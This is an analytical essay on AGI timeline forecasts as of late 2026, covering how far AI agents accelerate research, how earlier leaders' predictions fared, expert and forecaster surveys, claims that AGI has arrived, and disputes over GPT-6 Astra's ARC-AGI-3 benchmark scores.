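Agents are still less impressive when they do research alone. In July 2026, METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 worth of labor for each 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 per attempt, GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. Newer models would probably do better. But according to McCandlish's summary, reproduced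 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR still concluded in November that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

OpenAI's results vary greatly with the kind of work. Without help, its agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents have trouble planning experiments and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

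How much the loop shortens the time to AGI depends on whether the acceleration continues. Suppose AGI is six years away at the old pace. If research stays at double speed, AGI is three years away. If research goes twice as fast in the first year and four times as fast in the second, AGI is two years away. If the speed-up ends soon because AI runs out of work it can do, AGI is still nearly six years away.

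### Hassabis's missing abilities

Hassabis has long said that AI systems lack some abilities that AGI would need, including continual learning, better memory, long-term planning and the ability to come up with original hypotheses.

Current models lack continual learning because their parameters normally stop changing when training ends. Saved notes are a partial substitute, since good memory includes knowing which old details matter now. METR's long tasks require some planning toward a fixed goal, but a scientist with a five-year project also has to notice if the original goal was a bad one.

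Models struggle to form original hypotheses partly because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answer. At Davos, Hassabis said that a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment to check it, which takes longer. Choosing a good research question is even harder to reward, since it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking. METR's November results support Hassabis on this point, because designing a useful test for AI is a small example of deciding what to investigate.

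Hassabis has brought his forecast forward despite these apparent reasons to expect a late date. In May 2026 he told Axios that AGI could arrive in four years or less, a view that reflected his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He pointed to progress in agents and said that coding agents were already making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement".

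Neither reason explains how systems would gain the abilities they lack, but Hassabis may now think that ordinary engineering will produce them without a new breakthrough. He may also expect faster research to produce them sooner. At Davos he said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could work without people, but that it could speed things up if it did.

His estimate at Davos of "one or two missing ingredients" shows how much difference faster research could make. Suppose AGI needs two separate discoveries and researchers have a 30% chance of making each one in any given year. The chance that they make both within three years is 43%. If research goes twice as fast, three years count as six, and the chance rises to 78%. If only one discovery is missing, the chance is 66% even at the old speed. The 30% is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real number. But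 someone who sees AI speed up research can shorten their forecast by years without giving up the belief that today's systems lack some abilities.

That would also make Hassabis's dates less independent of Amodei's than they appear. Both forecasts would depend on AI accelerating AI research, and if it didn't, AGI would arrive later than either man expects.

### Chips and power

The amount of computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. A company that wants ten times as much computation in the same time, using the same kind of chip, needs ten times as many chips and ten times as much electricity. If its current data center uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, the next one would need ten. Chips that did twice as much work per watt would reduce that to five. The company could also train for three times as long,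 but extending a three-month run to nine months would delay the results by six months, which would slow the research loop.

AI that writes code quickly does not currently build power stations or chip factories, but it can help researchers find algorithms that need less computation. This is why METR's conclusion that Anthropic sped up without its training compute growing faster than before is important.

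Training also competes with other uses of the same chips. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, or almost $6 million over 250 working days. OpenAI pays less than list price, but it still can't use that computing power for experiments, new models or paying customers.

Reinforcement learning, a recent source of progress, may also run into this limit. A post on the forum LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold with little effect on its other uses of compute. Once it uses half, it can't even double the amount without ending all other training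 or buying more chips. The post still gave a median estimate of three years to AGI.

METR saw no evidence that compute, data or a lack of better algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back over the 12 months to autumn 2027. It was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Most of the leaders' dates for AGI are later than autumn 2027, and by then companies will depend on power stations and chip factories whose construction has to start now.

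## How earlier forecasts turned out and what outsiders expect

Most of the company leaders' dates for AGI are still in the future, but the dates for several of their shorter-term forecasts have passed, and most of those forecasts came true late or not at all. Academic researchers and professional forecasters usually expect slower progress, and many still put AGI in the 2040s or later, though some of their predictions about AI have been much too cautious.

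### Forecasts that have come due

| Said | Speaker | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 2023 | Amodei | A model that seems like a well-educated person in conversation | Aug. 2025 to Aug. 2026 | Roughly right as worded |
| April 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Jan. 2025 | Altman | Agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong |
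| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | Sept. 2025 | Wrong |
| Oct. 2025 | OpenAI | Automated research intern (a target) | Sept. 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Jan. 2026 | Amodei | AI does most or all of software engineering | July 2026 to Jan. 2027 | Still open; "all" looks unlikely |

Musk's forecast is the easiest to check. In April 2024 he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", in a remark that Marcus quotes. A few weeks after that deadline, he told an audience at Davos that such AI might exist by the end of 2026, according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026), which suggests he didn't think it existed yet. In 2024 he had argued that the hardware devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold every year. Even if that was true, he couldn't infer from it how much hardware an AI would need to be smarter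 than any one human.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Amodei said that in two to three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. Today's best models can probably do that on most subjects. His forecast is often quoted as human-level AI in two to three years, and that version turned out to be wrong. A well-educated human can do more than talk, and in July 2026 the best AI agent still failed at about five in six of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

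In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. His forecast was too early even for his own company, Anthropic, and much too early for others. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. According to OpenAI, its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, more than three months after Amodei's six-month deadline. If that was true inside a leading AI company, AI was very unlikely to be writing 90% of the world's code.

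His January 2026 forecast is harder to meet because it covers everything software engineers do from start to finish, including deciding what to build and checking whether it works, as well as writing code. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning accounted for a minimal fraction of its agents' output, and that people still judged which ideas to pursue. With about a month left, "maybe all" looks unachievable. Whether AI does "most" of the work depends on whether you count lines of code, hours or whole jobs.

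Altman's forecast about agents was probably about a year early, at least for OpenAI. Until June 2026, agents in its research organization ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Progress seems to have been slower elsewhere. The top score on the Remote Labor Index in autumn 2025 was 2.5%, and Zuckerberg was disappointed with agents. Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce, so his forecast was not strictly wrong.

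AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks public predictions, also marks Musk's and Altman's forecasts and Amodei's 90% claim as missed. By August it had settled five forecasts and counted only one as correct. That rate is a poor estimate of how often predictions about AI come true, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It also has AI models check its verdicts, and one of them, Grok, comes from Musk's company.

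One of the site's verdicts is debatable. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site marks this as missed because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That shows his advice was bad, but not whether AI reads scans better than radiologists. Hospitals might keep hiring radiologists for other parts of the job, or because the law requires it.

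### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met its target of building an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at list prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment also adds to the total.

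OpenAI has somewhat better evidence from how its staff ask for help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people where the questions went instead. This is what one would expect if agents had taken over some of the troubleshooting, a task that could reasonably be given to an intern.

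The company also had an AI agent classify whether tasks had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but they excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 100 tasks included 40 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 30 uncertain cases, the reported rate would be 57%, but the true rate would be 40% if all the uncertain tasks had failed.

People had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's definition, and human interns need help too. But the definition also includes tasks of a few days, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they presumably needed even more on those longer tasks.

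OpenAI probably met its target, but the target was modest. Its grading of the March 2028 target would be more convincing if the company published the tasks and the pass mark beforehand.

### Where skeptics were too slow

In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Three years earlier, a forecasting tournament had included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The superforecasters gave this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts in the field gave it 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which ran the tournament.

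AI Forecast Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with the correct forecast. He had bet with the researcher Paul Christiano about the medal. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put his own estimate at under 8% and Yudkowsky's at over 16%. Yudkowsky was closer, but he had not committed to saying that an AI would probably win the medal.

One surprise with a 2.3% chance doesn't prove much, but the surprises have continued. In April 2026 the institute asked a different panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, less than three weeks into the survey, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so the record had already risen by most of the amount that experts expected by December.

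*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems. If mathematicians accept the proof that Anthropic's mathematician announced in November 2026, the predicted outcome will have happened about 14 years before 2040.

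Company leaders have tended to set dates too early for AI changing how whole organizations work, while forecasters have tended to set dates too late for AI doing well on tests with clear tasks and checkable answers. There are only a handful of cases, but they are consistent with the difference between GDPval-style tasks and real jobs.

### A test for drift

Adding the stated gap to the date of each statement, as in the earlier tables, also makes it possible to measure how fast a forecast slips:

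drift = change in the implied date ÷ time between the statements

A drift of 1 means the predicted date moves a year later every year, so AGI is always the same number of years away. A drift of 0 means the date doesn't change, and a negative drift means it gets earlier.

| Speaker and milestone | Said | Gap | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, AI beyond all humans combined | April 2024 | 5 years | April 2029 |
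| Musk, same | June 2026 | 4 or 5 years | June 2030 to June 2031 |
| Musk, same | July 2026 | About 5 years | July 2031 |
| Amodei, better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Jan. 2025 | 2 to 3 years | Jan. 2027 to Jan. 2028 |
| Amodei, powerful AI | Jan. 2026 | As little as 1 to 2 years | Jan. 2027 to Jan. 2028 |

Between April 2024 and July 2026, Musk's date for AI surpassing humanity's combined intelligence moved back by 27 months, a drift of exactly 1 month per month elapsed. The exact match is partly luck. *Elon Musk says AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity* (Ratnam, 2026) reports a June post in which he said "4 or 5 years", and using that forecast instead gives a drift between 0.5 and 1. His forecast of AI smarter than any one human also slipped, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

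Amodei's drift is 0, which is to his credit, but his wording changed. In 2025 he gave the period in which he expected the system, whereas his later phrase, "as little as" one to two years, gives the earliest date he thought plausible. In February 2026 he gave only about even odds that it would arrive by early 2029. His expected date may therefore have moved later, even though the number people quote did not. Comparing only two statements can also hide changes between them, as it would with Hassabis's forecasts of January 2025 and October 2026.

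Drift does not by itself show that a forecaster is careless or dishonest. Someone who thinks AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in any given year, and never learns anything that changes this, will always see a 50% chance of it arriving within about 4.3 years. That would be reasonable if AGI depended on a breakthrough that could come at any time. It is a poor defense of Musk, because he based his forecasts on the growth of hardware. Steady growth reaches a given level at a particular time, so if his date keeps moving back, either hardware grew more slowly than he thought or he underestimated how much AGI would need.

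### Do short dates serve the companies?

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks AI companies have a financial motive for predicting that AGI will arrive soon. They "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", he said in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*. An early date for AGI gives investors a reason to invest now and engineers a reason to join now. It also makes politicians more likely to listen to the people building it. Kersting thinks even warnings of danger can help a company, because they suggest that it alone can be trusted with the technology.

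Company leaders have a financial incentive to predict that AGI will arrive soon, and some have made forecasts while seeking money, as Amodei did in the video for Anthropic's investors. But they may still believe those forecasts. To show that the incentive shortened them, one would need to know what the same people would have predicted without it.

In a blog post at the end of 2011, Shane Legg wrote that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. His company, DeepMind, was about a year old and needed investors, so he had some interest in the forecast. But a date some fifteen years away would have done little to attract them, and he did not bring it closer after Google bought the company or when the industry began to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. His example shows that a person can sincerely hold such a forecast,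 but it is weak evidence about leaders who first gave dates when they already had companies to fund.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offers another explanation in Barfield's article. People who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for companies that use them. This would produce a gap between company and university forecasts without anyone exaggerating, but the companies' average forecast would probably still be too early.

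Some statements from the companies run against their financial interests. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, on the weekend OpenAI published its evidence of faster research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A slowdown would probably cost OpenAI revenue, though strict rules could hurt smaller competitors more. Kersting could reply that Pachocki's call is exactly the kind of warning he meant.

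Academics have their own reasons to choose later dates. A professor who wrongly predicts AGI in three years risks more embarrassment than one who wrongly predicts it in thirty, because many colleagues will have made the later prediction too. AI research has also been through several "AI winters", periods when funding and reputations collapsed after researchers had promised too much. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, says this made the field averse to speculation. The essay adds that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon.

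A bet gives a forecaster a personal reason to be accurate. Marcus says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars on Musk's predictions and got no answer. Musk could easily afford to lose, so his silence is weak evidence about what he believes.

Incentives probably affect how companies present their AGI dates more than they affect what their leaders believe. Anthropic chose a more striking version of its forecast for the public when it dropped the word "could" in announcing its White House submission, but it had not necessarily changed its mind.

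### What outsiders expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called LEAP, whose panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May results. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

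Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, and the year in which that would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happened, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' answers imply a probability of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine median answers to separate questions.

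In an earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to estimate how many of their colleagues would choose each scenario, then mistakenly reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose rapid, would have answered 25% for rapid. The institute later corrected the error, which readers discussed under its *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw* also criticized the question for offering only those three scenarios, with no option to reject all of them.

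AI Impacts, a research project, has run a larger survey since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announced the latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. AI Impacts asks respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

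The year in which researchers gave this a 50% chance has moved a long way, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports:

| Survey | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The implied date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, a drift of about −2.4 years per calendar year. An older survey makes the change look smaller. Researchers surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds by 2040 to 2050 (Müller and Bostrom, 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*), but they were asked about the easier standard of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

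AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and about 10% answered. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team tries to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. It also checked who had replied in 2023 and found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a balanced sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less than they used to. AI Impacts says the forecasts are rough estimates.

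Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and update it later. In July 2026 about 1,800 forecasters put "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the first general AI system in October 2032. Each question lists tests that a system must pass. The tests for weakly general AI include a simple Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an Atari game. Those for the first general AI system include a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, and assembling a model car from instructions. A system could pass all of these and still be unable to hold most jobs. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts for general AI have gone from about 50 years away to about five, even for questions that require robotics.

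The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, makes its forecasts with a mathematical model instead of a poll. The milestone it follows most closely is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model estimated when this would happen from METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group said its dates had become slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them. An Automated Coder would be an important step toward AGI but could be useless at law or medicine.

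A small poll suggests that some researchers expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2024. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had worked on AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 47% thought AGI already existed or would within two years, and another 19% expected it in three to five years. However, 52% thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much easier standard to meet than LEAP's.

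| Forecasters | Asked | What must exist | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | Dec. 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | Dec. 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 |
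| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | AI that passes a short list of tests | Aug. 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | AI that passes harder tests, including robotics | Oct. 2032 |
| Cybernews, 103 researchers | Oct. 2026 | AI as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks | 2029 to 2031 |

### Differences of definition and differences of belief

The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. Its date for machines that can do every *task* is 2042, and its date for machines that can take over every *occupation* is 2098. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a similarly large gap in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, with dates of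 2047 and 2116.

Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because respondents estimated when occupations would become fully automatable, not when employers would automate them. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the 2024 survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps respondents picture a test when asked about "every task" and a job such as nursing when asked about "every occupation". Whatever the reason, many researchers do not seem to have a settled date in mind, so both medians deserve less weight than their precision suggests.

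Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, gives separate forecasts for what AI will be able to do and how much it will be used. In *My AI Opinions*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it reaches that point. Someone could therefore cite him for a date in the mid-2030s or the mid-2040s, depending on whether they meant ability or use.

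Amodei gives a 50% chance that his "country of geniuses" will exist by early 2029 and a 90% chance by early 2036, whereas the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Definitions cannot explain this gap. Amodei's system must reach a higher level of ability than LEAP's AGI, but only in most fields, while LEAP's must be competent in every non-physical occupation, so the two are probably about equally hard to build. The time the panel would take to agree that AGI existed may explain part of the gap, but hardly a decade of it.

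Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about whether AI will greatly accelerate AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself, but the academics were more skeptical than those at companies that this would lead to explosive growth. The interviews were a year before METR studied Anthropic's pace, so some of the academics may have changed their minds since.

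Experts also disagree with one another and are unsure of their own answers, which a single median doesn't show. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts.

Another question in the 2026 LEAP survey depends much less on how terms are defined. It asked when an AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as METR measures them. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey began, the record was 1.5 hours. Even if it had kept doubling every seven months, METR's older trend, it would have reached eight hours around September 2027, so the median expert forecast implies that progress will slow considerably. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes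 in March 2026, the same trend reaches eight hours around the end of 2026.

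## Claims that AGI has already arrived

Most surveyed experts still put AGI years or decades away, but several people in the industry have said it already exists. They meant different things by the term, and some gave no definition.

### Who has said it

Two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, made an early claim in an October 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that models such as ChatGPT were general because a single system could handle almost any subject and perform tasks nobody had trained it for. They compared these models with ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was slow and unreliable but general-purpose. Their claim concerned the models' breadth rather than their skill, and it corresponds to Level 1, "Emerging", on DeepMind's grid, where Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT.

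In December 2025 Altman said on Kantrowitz's podcast that AGI "went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. He conceded that models still could not notice they were bad at something and learn it on their own, as a toddler can. He suggested moving on to superintelligence, by which he meant a system that would make a better US president or head of a large company than any person, even one helped by AI. In August 2026 he told TIME that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The two statements are inconsistent, so Altman was either using two definitions of AGI or using the word loosely.

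Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI" on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026. Fridman had asked about an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang pointed out that the company didn't have to last, so a simple app that was briefly very popular would be enough. He said 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia, so his claim was much weaker than the quote alone suggests. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, Huang has since called GPT-6 Astra AGI too. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, so he has an interest in its success.

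Greg Brockman went further than Altman at Astra's launch on September 3, 2026. Axios reported that he closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces a New Stack report with a more cautious version of his remarks, in which he calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and says it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

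According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, Brockman's reasoning was that one system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, using the same software as people. That is decent evidence of generality, but such a system could still be worse than people at most jobs, which is the comparison that matters under OpenAI's Charter.

| Said | Speaker | Claim | Definition or basis |
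|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | AGI is "already here" | Breadth of subjects and tasks |
| Feb. 2024 | Musk, first lawsuit | GPT-4 is AGI | Mostly exam results |
| Dec. 2025 | Altman | AGI "went whooshing by" | None |
| March 2026 | Huang | "We've achieved AGI" | An AI that builds a $1 billion company, however briefly |
| Sept. 2026 | Brockman | "I think we're there" | Left to the reader |
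| Sept. 2026 | Huang | Astra is AGI | Not stated |

### What OpenAI has formally declared

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. When a reporter asked Brockman whether the company was declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Blick found this convenient, since nobody can refute a feeling. Brockman's claim was also easier to make and less informative than a declaration under the old agreement would have been, because no payments to Microsoft depended on it.

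In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said OpenAI had at first imagined a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

OpenAI did formally declare that Astra had crossed a different threshold, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release for more safety tests after determining that the model might reach that level, and it restricted access to the most powerful hacking abilities. Brockman's remark about AGI led to no comparable measures.

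TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* concluded that, without a GDPval score for Astra, OpenAI's case for AGI rested mostly on specialized tests. Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader measure in OpenAI's tables, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If Astra's breadth makes it AGI, Fable 5.1 probably qualifies as well.

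### The games in ARC-AGI-3

Astra's most disputed score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet cofounded. An agent enters an unfamiliar, turn-based game with no instructions, so it has to try actions to see what they do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, and people can solve all of them. The test also measures how many actions the agent needs, because a system that tries everything until something works has not learned the game as a person would.

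Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By summer, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

On the day of Astra's launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two top scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and the software condenses the older parts of a long session so that the model can go on using them. ARC Prize tested each harness at six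 levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. Even at the "none" setting, where there should have been little hidden reasoning to keep, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of earlier play, so the Standard score seems to depend heavily on how well Astra takes notes.

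There are good arguments for both harnesses. The adapter is in one way the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they tried a minute ago. OpenAI says its settings better match real-world use and do not specifically target the test. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way too, which Astra has not yet done.

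Many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol had used a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published this comparison itself, and gave the correct one as 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI already knew how much the settings mattered, having published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Tripling Sol's 7.8% gives about 23%, a rough guess but a better figure to compare with 99.9%.

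ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Whether Astra is efficient depends on how efficiency is measured. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions needed to remain a difference between people and AI.

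People are still far cheaper than Astra. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. At those rates, the cost of Astra's run would have covered more than 1,000 human attempts, even if every one had succeeded.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its other cofounder, Mike Knoop, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Earlier results support this caution, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

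Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote Chollet's view that AGI will exist when nobody can create tests that are easy for people and impossible for AI. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Few people find either easy, so if the next version of its benchmark depends on them, ARC Prize may be running out of tests that ordinary people pass and AI fails.

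### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and most are divided into smaller parts. General knowledge, for instance, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A score of 100% means AGI.

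The paper describes the tasks but does not prescribe a fixed set of questions, so anyone can carry out the assessment with the best tests available at the time.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
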